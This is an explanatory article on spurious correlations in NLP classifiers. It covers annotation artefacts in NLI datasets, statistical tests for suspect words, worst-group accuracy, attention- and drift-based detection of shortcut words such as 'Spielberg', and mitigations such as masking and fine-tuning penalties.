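# Finding and mitigating spurious correlations in natural language processing models

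## What a spurious correlation is, and how reliance on one is measured

Natural language processing (NLP) models mostly learn a task from texts that people have already labelled. A film review classifier, for instance, learns from thousands of reviews, each labelled by whether the reviewer liked the film. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2021) give a review that such a classifier gets wrong. The reviewer calls the director Steven Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" and then complains that this time he "just didn't do it for me". The review is plainly negative, but the classifier labelled it positive. The paper attributes this error to Spielberg's name having occurred mostly in positive reviews during training. The same model labelled a passage praising the New York subway as negative, because the phrase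 "New York Subway" had mostly appeared with negative labels.

The link between the director's name and the positive label is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of the task, which is to judge what the reviewer thought of the film. Spielberg's films have often had good reviews, but his name does not make a sentence positive. A genuine feature, such as the word "masterpiece" or "boring" in a review, bears on the correct label because of how the task is defined. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions. Tianlu Wang and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, as many papers do, but a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that no model uses. An annotation artefact is a spurious correlation created by the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples. *Measure and Improve Robustness in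 NLP Models*, a survey by Xuezhi Wang, Haohan Wang and Yang (2021), lists other names for much the same thing, including "dataset bias" and "group shift".

### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed set. One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression over a bag of words, counts the words in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the products to a score s, and turns the score into a probability of the positive label, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Zhao Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted such a model to film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". The name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal had a more strongly negative weight than the word "failure". Their follow-up, *Robustness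 to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), describes a classifier that labelled the review "Really good movie" negative because the weight of −0.236 for "movie" outweighed the weight of 0.231 for "good".

Nothing went wrong in the training of these models. Ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

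average loss = (1/n) × the sum of loss(prediction for text i, label of text i)

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose that 100 training reviews name Spielberg, that 90 of them are positive, and that the model can use no other evidence. If it ignores the name and gives both labels a probability of 0.5, its average loss on these reviews is 0.69. If it gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 whenever the name occurs, the average falls to 0.33, the lowest possible. The loss on the ten negative reviews rises from 0.69 to 2.30, but the lower loss on the 90 positive reviews outweighs this. Real reviews contain other evidence, so the name reduces the loss by less, but it still helps as long as the genuine evidence leaves some doubt, as a negated or sarcastic adjective might. The loss formula has no term for whether a word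 is relevant to the task.

The usual test, on a randomly chosen part of the dataset that is held out from training, doesn't reveal the problem, because Spielberg's name correlates with positive labels there too and a classifier that relies on it still scores well. Zhao Wang and Culotta point out that relying on the name does harm once the data change, for instance when Spielberg makes a bad film, and that such shortcuts can be unfair even before that. In collections of toxic comments, words for certain ethnic groups correlate with toxicity because those groups are often the victims of harassment, so a classifier may flag harmless comments that mention them.

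From 2018 the usual starting point for a text classifier was a pretrained encoder, a network trained on a large body of unlabelled text to turn words into vectors that reflect their context. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best known of these, *BERT*, on books and Wikipedia articles. They picked 15% of the word pieces, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Users adapt BERT to a task by adding a single output layer and fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples. This worked very well by the standards of the time, but fine-tuning still minimises an average loss over labelled data. Pretraining gives the model far richer features than a bag of words does, but it doesn't determine which of them the model will use.

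### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

Much of the early evidence about shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" are labeled a contradiction. This pair comes from MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The older Stanford dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000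 pairs and was built the same way, with image captions as premises. MNLI's "matched" test set covers the five genres that also appear in the training data, and its "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers who must invent three sentences per premise fall into routines. They tested this by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a sentence contradicts a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier should do no better than always giving the most frequent label. They used fastText, which looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, about twice what always giving the most frequent label would achieve.

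They then split each test set into "Easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" examples, which it got wrong, and tested three NLI models that were strong at the time on both parts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), to represent them all.

| Test set | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all | DIIN, Easy | DIIN, Hard |
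|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The hypothesis-only classifier scored less than two points lower on the mismatched genres than on the matched ones. Changing the genre therefore does little to expose these artefacts, presumably because workers following the same instructions wrote the hypotheses in all ten genres.

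Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that predicted the labels by ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)). PMI is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. The words associated with contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many SNLI captions are about dogs. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise had "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses added plausible but unstated details, with words like "tall", "sad" or "because". Length also varied with the label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

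Some of these artefacts come from the instructions given to crowd workers. The SNLI guidelines used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral case. Workers seem to have copied the pattern. Deleting the Easy examples would not fix the dataset, because once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word appears mostly in entailment and neutral examples and becomes a new artefact that points away from contradiction.

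### Which correlations count as spurious

A ranking by PMI has a weakness: words that occur once or twice come out on top by accident, so researchers have to set an arbitrary minimum frequency. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced it with a standard statistical test. Take a word that occurs n times in the dataset, and let p be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label. If the word has no link with the label, p should be close to a baseline p0, which is 1/3 when there are three equally frequent labels. The test statistic is

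z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Suppose a word occurs 400 times, and 60% of those occurrences are in contradictions. Its z is then about 11.3. A word with the same share but only 10 occurrences has a z of about 1.8. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and correcting for testing them all at once (at a significance level of 0.01) puts the threshold at a z of about 5, so only the more common word counts as suspicious.

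Gardner and colleagues found many more suspect words in SNLI than an analysis using PMI had, including ordinary ones. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Common words can score high because z grows with the number of occurrences. A word that occurs 10,000 times crosses the threshold if 36% of its occurrences have a given label instead of 33%. Such a word is not independent of the label but is nearly useless for predicting it, so a high z does not imply a large effect.

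Collecting more data does not remove the artefact. In the paper's model of biased annotation, with two labels, an annotator who sees a word with the "wrong" label discards the example with probability r and draws another. The word then has the "right" label in 1/(2 − r) of the examples that contain it. For r = 0.5 that is two thirds, however large the dataset grows. Because z increases with the square root of n, more data only makes the artefact easier to detect.

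The test's baseline reflects a strong claim by Gardner and colleagues that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. They apply this even to "amazing" in film reviews, because the word can be negated or sarcastic and a competent speaker would not judge a review by its presence alone. The word usually accompanies praise because of what people tend to write in reviews, and a model can exploit this pattern without understanding any sentence. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. Their concern is with datasets meant to test linguistic competence, and the claim is easier to accept for that purpose than as a general account of what a model should ignore.

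Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this groups together very different correlations. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive label. Some reviewers may well dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. In causal terms, the label is invariant to changes in "pizza" but not to changes in "amazing".

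Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word never changes the label. The grammar also shows that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing the word flips it. Each sentence consists of a dish, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. If the grammar pairs pizza with praise and sushi with complaint, "pizza" predicts the label, although changing the dish never changes it. If half of all sentences contain a negation, equally often in positive and negative ones, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one flips it. All single words become uninformative only under such perfect balance, which natural text will almost never have. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between word and label is necessary but not sufficient for a harmful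 artefact, and that somebody who knows the task has to judge which correlations are dangerous. On this view, the z-test yields a list of candidates for that person to judge.

The argument leaves negation in an awkward place. The label of an NLI pair does depend on "not", so the word fails Eisenstein's criterion for an artefact, and yet it was one of the correlations that started the whole discussion. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with it by means of two quantities from the theory of causation:

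- The probability of necessity of a feature for a label is the probability that an example with both would lose the label if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that an example with neither would acquire the label if one put the feature in.

For "Spielberg" and a positive label, necessity and sufficiency are both close to zero, so the name is an irrelevant feature. By contrast, "not" is necessary in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and would no longer do so if the word were removed. But "not" is not sufficient, because many hypotheses that contain it don't contradict their premises. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as spurious to the degree that it falls short of sufficiency. They concede that by this standard almost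 everything in language is somewhat spurious, since context can modify the effect of any word, but the distinction between irrelevant features and features that are necessary but not sufficient still holds. They add that a single word's correlation with a label can have two sources. Some of the link between "not" and contradiction comes from the word's meaning, and the rest is an annotation artefact, created by crowd workers who negated the premise to save time.

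The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features matters in practice. A model should give the same answer whatever the director's name, but it has to take "not" into account. Joshi and colleagues compared an artificial irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, with a necessary one, the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis. They grouped the examples by feature, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa-large (a successor of BERT) on one group and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, the choice of training group made little difference. With word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Inferring "the entire week"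 from "the whole week" requires vocabulary, while inferring a cold place from northern Canada requires geography. When the researchers erased the feature from the model's internal vectors, accuracy hardly changed for the exclamation marks but dropped sharply for word overlap.

### Accuracy where the correlation fails

Researchers measure the damage from a shortcut by comparing a model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, on two kinds of test data. In-distribution accuracy uses data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy uses data in which the training correlation is absent or reversed, such as negative reviews of Spielberg's films when the training reviews of them were mostly positive.

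A model's measured reliance on a spurious correlation depends heavily on how researchers build the test set. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, which a model that equates overlap with entailment gets wrong. BERT got 12.9% of such pairs right on HANS, an existing test set built for this purpose, but 82.5% right on those from MNLI's own development data. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives ("The senators were helped by the managers"), so a low score there reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity with the constructions. BERT did worse on these pairs than on entailed pairs in both tests, scoring above 96% on the latter, but a single test set is not enough to measure how strongly a model relies on a shortcut.

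Worst-group accuracy needs no new data. One divides the test examples into groups by label and spurious feature, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. Imagine 1,000 film reviews with these results:

| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no Spielberg | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Negative, no Spielberg | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Positive, names Spielberg | 80 | 80 | 100% |
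| Negative, names Spielberg | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Overall accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy is 30%. Worst-group accuracy can be computed only after someone has identified the spurious feature, and the worst group is often very small. In this example it contains 20 reviews, so a single review changes worst-group accuracy by five points.

A model can also be trained to improve worst-group accuracy directly, by minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that this alone did not help large networks, because they can fit every training example. Their training loss is then near zero in all groups, and the failure shows only on new data. With stronger regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data so closely, worst-group accuracy rose by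 10 to 40 percentage points on one NLI task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Reducing reliance on spurious correlations can also lower overall performance. When Zhao Wang and Culotta deleted suspected spurious words from their sentiment classifiers, performance rose by up to 20 or 30 points on examples where those words had misled the model and fell by about 20 points on examples where they had helped. There were more examples of the second kind, so the combined score fell.

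### A correlation in the data and a model that relies on it

The success of a hypothesis-only classifier proves that SNLI and MNLI contain artefacts, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues inferred from the performance gap between Easy and Hard examples that NLI models rely heavily on artefacts, but Hard examples could also be harder for a model that compares the two sentences properly. A dataset may also contain many artefacts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns in SNLI that such a classifier misses but can exploit once it also receives the last noun of the premise.

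A more direct check is to train a model on complete pairs and remove the premise at test time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT scored 35.5% on matched MNLI under this condition, almost the same as the 35.4% from always choosing the most frequent label, whereas an older recurrent network still reached 45.2%. This suggests that BERT relied little on cues in the hypothesis alone. Gardner and colleagues did find an effect of single words when they gave models one word and left the other sentence empty. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the contradiction label 12.5 points more probability, on average, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Both experiments use inputs unlike anything in the training data, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge of their own, and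 models may behave differently on complete pairs.

Edited examples avoid that difficulty. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of test that use them. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as replacing Spielberg's name with another director's, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the true label and checks that the prediction changes to match. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the editing for NLI. It writes each suspected pattern as a true-or-false expression about the premise and the hypothesis, and a language model then rewrites the example as little as possible to remove the pattern.

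Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used a sensitivity test. They took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis and any artefacts in it unchanged. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer. Models with access to both sentences mostly changed their answers to match the new premise, even when the hypothesis strongly signalled the old label. The experiments covered one model, RoBERTa-base, and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on whole inputs sometimes rely on one part alone, depending on the task and the data.

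## Masking shortcut words in reviews and biographies

Anyone who suspects that "Spielberg" is a shortcut can check by editing a few reviews. Finding suspicious words is harder because a dataset contains tens of thousands of words. Researchers had mostly relied on intuition or on reading a model's errors, which takes expertise and finds only a few shortcuts per task. Tianlu Wang and colleagues tried to automate the search. Their method ranks words by their importance in a trained BERT classifier, then applies two filters to remove words that are genuinely relevant to the task. They also hid the remaining words from the classifier to see whether it became more robust. The search worked fairly well, but hiding the words helped much less.

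### Three filters for finding shortcut words

BERT processes a text in layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position by mixing in information from the other positions. A set of attention weights, which add up to 1, determines how much comes from each position, and each layer has several of these sets, called heads. BERT also places a special marker at the start of each text, and the classifier's output layer uses only the final vector at that marker. The attention weight from the marker to a word in the last layer is therefore a first indication of how much that word influenced the prediction.

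One review is not enough to rank a word, so the method averages over the dataset. Suppose a word occurs m times. Let a_j be its attention weight at occurrence j, and p_j the probability that the model predicts for the label there. Then

importance = (1/m) × the sum of (a_j × p_j) − a penalty for rarity

Multiplying by p_j makes confident predictions count for more. The penalty shrinks as a word becomes more common, which avoids the problem rare words cause in PMI rankings. The paper's text and pseudocode average the same quantities in slightly different ways.

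As an invented example, suppose that in film reviews "Spielberg" always has an attention weight of 0.30 and the predicted probability is always 0.90. The product is 0.27, and a rarity penalty of 0.05 lowers the importance to 0.22. "Good", with a weight of 0.24 and a probability of 0.85, has a product of 0.20 and loses only 0.01 because it is so common, which leaves 0.19. This first filter therefore places both words near the top of the list, far above "the", but the scores don't show that one is a name and the other an opinion.

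The second filter compares datasets that share a task but differ in subject, such as reviews of films and reviews of restaurants. A genuine word should matter in both, while a shortcut usually belongs to one. For each word the method computes

difference = normalised importance in the first dataset − normalised importance in the second

and treats the words with the largest differences as suspects. Normalising puts the scores from the two datasets on a common scale. The printed formula for this step takes the logarithm of the importance score. A logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and the rarity penalty can push a score below zero, but the paper does not explain how to treat such words. Anyone who reimplements the method has to decide, for instance by dropping them.

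The third filter replaces each suspect word with synonyms in the texts that contain it and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. A large change marks the word as a shortcut. The table shows the results of the second and third filters for three words, again with invented numbers.

| Word | Dataset searched | Importance there | Importance in the other dataset | Difference | Accuracy with the word | Accuracy with synonyms |
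|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | films | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Spielberg | films | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 90% | 76% |
| delicious | restaurants | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 96% | 95% |

The second filter removes "good" because the word matters in both datasets. "Delicious" is a genuine reason to call a restaurant review positive, but without a third filter it would look the most spurious of the three words. Hardly anyone calls a film delicious, so its importance differs most between the datasets. Replacing it with "tasty" changes little because the classifier has learned to treat the two words alike. The closest thing to a synonym for "Spielberg" is another director's name. That name isn't associated with praise in the training data, so substituting it removes the word the classifier relied on and changes its accuracy on these reviews.

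Replacing one director's name with another is the invariance test described in the previous section, and the method here applies it to a list of words. An ideal classifier should pass the test for all of them, since substituting "tasty" leaves a review's label unchanged, just as substituting another director's name does. The filter works only if the classifier has learned genuine words together with their synonyms but shortcut words in isolation. It can fail if the classifier mishandles a rare synonym such as "scrumptious", which makes a genuine word look like a shortcut. It can also miss a shortcut if two interchangeable words both correlate with the label, because swapping them then doesn't change the prediction. The second filter can miss shortcuts too, because two datasets can share an artefact. *UNMASK* closes this gap by testing suspected patterns directly through edits.

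### How many of the suspects were real

Tianlu Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each word on the resulting lists was spurious. The lists came from SST-2, a standard dataset of about 67,000 short training texts from film reviews with positive or negative labels, and from Yelp, a collection of reviews of restaurants and other businesses. For SST-2, the annotators confirmed one of the top 50 words as spurious after the first filter and 16 of the top 50 after all three. For Yelp, the number rose from nine to 28.

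The low starting values partly reflect well on the classifiers. If only one of the 50 most important words on SST-2 was spurious, the model was relying mostly on words relevant to the task. This is also why ranking words by importance is nearly useless for finding shortcuts without the later filters. Even the final SST-2 list consisted mostly of false alarms, though precision was slightly better for the first ten words, at 0.40. A person still has to check the list, but reading 50 words is far less work than reading a whole vocabulary.

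Precision doesn't show how many shortcuts the search missed, and nobody knows how many a set of film reviews contains. A second experiment came closer to measuring what the search missed. The task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies, where gendered words such as "she" or "his" are obvious candidates for shortcuts. Nine of the 12 gendered words the researchers had in mind appeared in the top 50. Gendered words are easy to find in one respect, since almost every biography contains several, whereas a given director's name occurs in a tiny fraction of film reviews.

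### Hiding the words from the classifier

The simplest remedy for a known shortcut word is to replace it with the mask token from BERT's pretraining. Tianlu Wang and colleagues masked only words that the annotators had confirmed, so their mitigation results measure the effect of masking with a list checked by people. A fully automatic version would have masked all 50 words on the SST-2 list, including the 34 that the annotators had not confirmed.

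They tried masking at training time, at test time, and at both. Masking at training time hides the word in the training texts, so fine-tuning cannot connect it with a label. If the word then appears in a new review, the classifier has only its pretrained representation of the word to use. Masking at test time hides the word in each new text and needs no retraining, but the classifier learned its other weights while the shortcut was available, and it now lacks a cue it used in training. Masking at both times makes training and test texts alike. Other words may still carry some of the same information, however, such as the name of a women's college in a biography without pronouns.

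The researchers first tested whether masking helped classifiers transfer from one kind of review to another. Masking raised the SST-2 accuracy of a classifier trained on kitchen product reviews from 71.45% to 72.82%. On the other transfers, accuracy fell or barely changed. The 1.37-point gain is hard to interpret because the researchers did not report how much results varied across repeated training runs. Fine-tuning the same model from different random starting points can give noticeably different results on unfamiliar data.

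The small gains are not very surprising, because the second filter selects words that matter in one dataset but not in the other. A shortcut peculiar to kitchen reviews will seldom occur in a film review, so it can seldom mislead the classifier there. Masking it during training could still help indirectly, by making the classifier learn more from the genuine words around it, but this doesn't address most of the differences between kitchen and film reviews.

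A more direct test used reviews that contained shortcut words and that the original model had misclassified. The original model's accuracy on these was therefore zero, and masking raised it to 0.24 at best. This must mean 24%, not 0.24 percentage points, because the original model was right on 99.15% of a set of 10,000 reviews and so made at most 85 errors there. Correcting even one of them would raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. Masking thus fixed about a quarter of the errors, or some 20 reviews at most. Over three quarters of the errors remained after the researchers hid the words that supposedly caused them, so many of these reviews were presumably difficult for other reasons too.

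In the biographies, masking only at training time or only at test time reduced the gap in accuracy between women and men from 5.48 percentage points to as little as 0.86. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women, which had been higher, fell from 99.50% to 92.40%. If the gap is the plain difference between the two accuracies, accuracy for men also fell, from about 94.0% to somewhere between 91.5% and 93.3%. Masking at both training and test time left a gap of 4.60 points, nearly as large as before. The method had found most of the gendered words, but masking them did not produce a classifier that was both fairer and accurate.

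Later work on masking has run into similar limits. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to do without annotators and without a separate search. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three kinds of text and tested it on a fourth, rotating among film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets. At each training step they estimated every word piece's importance from the gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in the vector for that piece. They flagged the most important quarter of each text and added a penalty to the loss:

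total loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × the average squared importance of the flagged pieces

The full version also masked the flagged pieces, had a language model fill in the blanks, and trained the classifier to represent the original and altered texts similarly. These additions barely changed the average results.

This procedure treats "Spielberg" and "masterpiece" alike, since both would be in the top quarter. Accordingly, choosing words by importance worked about as well on reviews as choosing them at random. Harkare and colleagues measured how much F1, a score that combines precision and recall, differed between the kinds of text used in training and a new kind. For film, product and hotel reviews, the gap was 0.017, 0.021 and 0.031 with importance-guided selection and 0.016, 0.018 and 0.033 with random selection. On tweets, the hardest case, guided selection did somewhat better, with a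 gap of 0.244 against 0.261. The standard deviation over eight runs was 0.015 for guided selection and 0.020 for random selection, so the advantage is about as large as the typical difference between runs. For the review datasets, the standard deviations were below 0.01. Given this much variation between runs, the gain of 1.37 points from kitchen reviews to SST-2 might be genuine but would need several runs to confirm.

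The same researchers also tested, on a larger scale, whether shifts in a word's importance between datasets reflect reliance on words that belong to one dataset. If they do, bigger shifts should go with bigger losses in transfer. The researchers computed average importance vectors for two datasets and measured how much their directions differed. The correlation between this difference and the transfer loss was only 0.21 when each dataset had its own model and 0.007 when one model processed both. A difference in importance may still help to identify individual shortcut words, as the annotators' judgements suggest, but the total shift did not usefully predict how badly a classifier would transfer.

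The amount of masking matters too. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) studies classifiers that sort medical papers by study type. Masking 30% of the training examples gave the best score on ordinary test papers, while masking 50% gave the best score on deliberately altered ones. Heavier masking suppressed more spurious cues but also removed words that helped classification.

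### Whether attention identifies the right words

The first filter depends on the assumption that attention weights explain a prediction. An attention weight shows how much information a head takes from a position in the text, but not what that information is or which label it favours. By the last layer, each position's vector also contains information from its neighbours, so a high weight on "Spielberg" may partly reflect the adjective before it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) object to Tianlu Wang and colleagues' method on related grounds, arguing that redundant information in a text can distort attention scores and make them a misleading guide to shortcuts.

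One way to settle such disputes is to plant a shortcut, so that the right answer is known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used this approach to test methods that score the importance of words. They inserted new tokens into copies of real examples and set the labels according to those tokens, for instance by the order of a pair. A good method should rank the inserted tokens highest, but none did so reliably. Their performance depended on the type of shortcut and on each method's settings.

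Eshuijs and colleagues planted a shortcut closer to the Spielberg case. They cut film reviews from IMDb down to two sentences each and swapped actors' names so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tested it on about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

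| Test reviews | Name linked with praise | Original name | Name linked with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A classifier can learn a strong shortcut from very few examples. A name that contradicted the rest of the review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a contradicting name. When they appeared in 0.1%, and only 80% of a name's occurrences carried the expected label, accuracy still fell by about four points.

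To trace how the name affected the prediction, the researchers ran the model on a review with a planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much the output changed. This revealed two main stages. An early layer added information to the model's representation of the name, and a few attention heads in the last layers carried the result to the position where the model makes its prediction, pushing it towards one label. For the name linked with criticism, copying only the values along this pathway reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so the pathway explains much, but not all, of the effect.

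These heads put more attention on the planted names than on random ones, which is some support for using attention as a first filter. But Eshuijs and colleagues got a better score by multiplying each attention weight by how strongly the information the head carries from that word favours one label over the other, which attention weights alone don't measure. Their score separated planted names from other names about as well as LIME, an established method that changes the text and observes how the output changes, and the separation was clearer than LIME's when the cut-off was not known in advance. It needed one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000.

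Knowing which heads carry the shortcut let the researchers switch off those heads instead of masking the name. The average loss of accuracy from a contradicting name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews containing the name linked with praise, where accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the original name. This is a much better tradeoff than masking achieved in the biographies. However, the result comes from one small model and one type of planted shortcut, and in other networks later heads are known to take over when researchers disable earlier ones.

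### Words that drift together during fine-tuning

Importance scores identify a shortcut after the model has learned it, but they don't explain how the model comes to treat a name or an ordinary noun as praise. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) investigates this using word vectors. The researchers fed RoBERTa one word at a time, averaged the last layer's output into a single vector for each word, and listed the words with the most similar vectors. Comparing a word's lists from before and after fine-tuning shows how training changed which words the model represents as similar to it.

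In SST-2, 92% of the examples with "spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the name's neighbours included "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable". In Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the neighbours of "Canada" similarly changed from Spain, Australia and Italy to "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and a number of insults. Fine-tuning had moved both words towards words that genuinely indicate the label they tended to appear with. The output layer can hardly treat "spielberg" and "remarkable" differently once their vectors are nearly the same.

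Chew and colleagues turned this drift into a score. They take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest afterwards, and give each neighbour to a reference classifier f, which returns the probability of the positive (or toxic) label. The score is the average change:

spurious score = (1/100) × the sum of |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|

To test it, they filtered a sample of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. "Movie" then scored 67.4 percentage points, compared with 0.09 after training on unfiltered reviews. "Film", which they had not filtered on, scored 0.03 in both cases, although it had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning. The model had learned the shortcut for "movie" but not for its synonym, which is the pattern that the synonym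 filter of Tianlu Wang and colleagues depends on.

The drift score also works as a search method, and it needs only one dataset. Annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 words for SST-2 as spurious, compared with the 32% that Tianlu Wang and colleagues had found. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and asked annotators different questions. Chew and colleagues asked whether each word was causally related to the labels, and annotators judged that "not" and "problem", among others, were not. Masking the confirmed words would therefore remove information that the classifier needs. Because the question had only two possible answers, annotators could not mark features such as "not" as necessary but not sufficient. The score also involves some circularity, because natural data provides no unbiased reference classifier and the researchers instead used the one they had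 fine-tuned on the suspect dataset.

If the trouble comes from words drifting during fine-tuning, one can try to limit the drift instead of hiding the words. Chew and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- Freeze the pretrained network and train only the output layer.
- Train everything, but add a penalty for the distance between each word's current vector and its pretrained one.
- Train everything, but add a penalty for changes in the network's parameters, the sum of (θ_i − θ_i at the start)² over all parameters.
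- Freeze the network and train only the output layer and some additional input vectors, a technique known as prompt tuning.

None of these methods requires a list of shortcut words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. "Same correlation" means test texts filtered in the same way as the training data, and "correlation absent" means unfiltered test texts that contain at least one of the planted words. In Jigsaw the planted word was "people", which occurred only in toxic training comments.

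| Training | Amazon, same correlation | Amazon, correlation absent | Jigsaw, same correlation | Jigsaw, correlation absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen network | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on word vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary, on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

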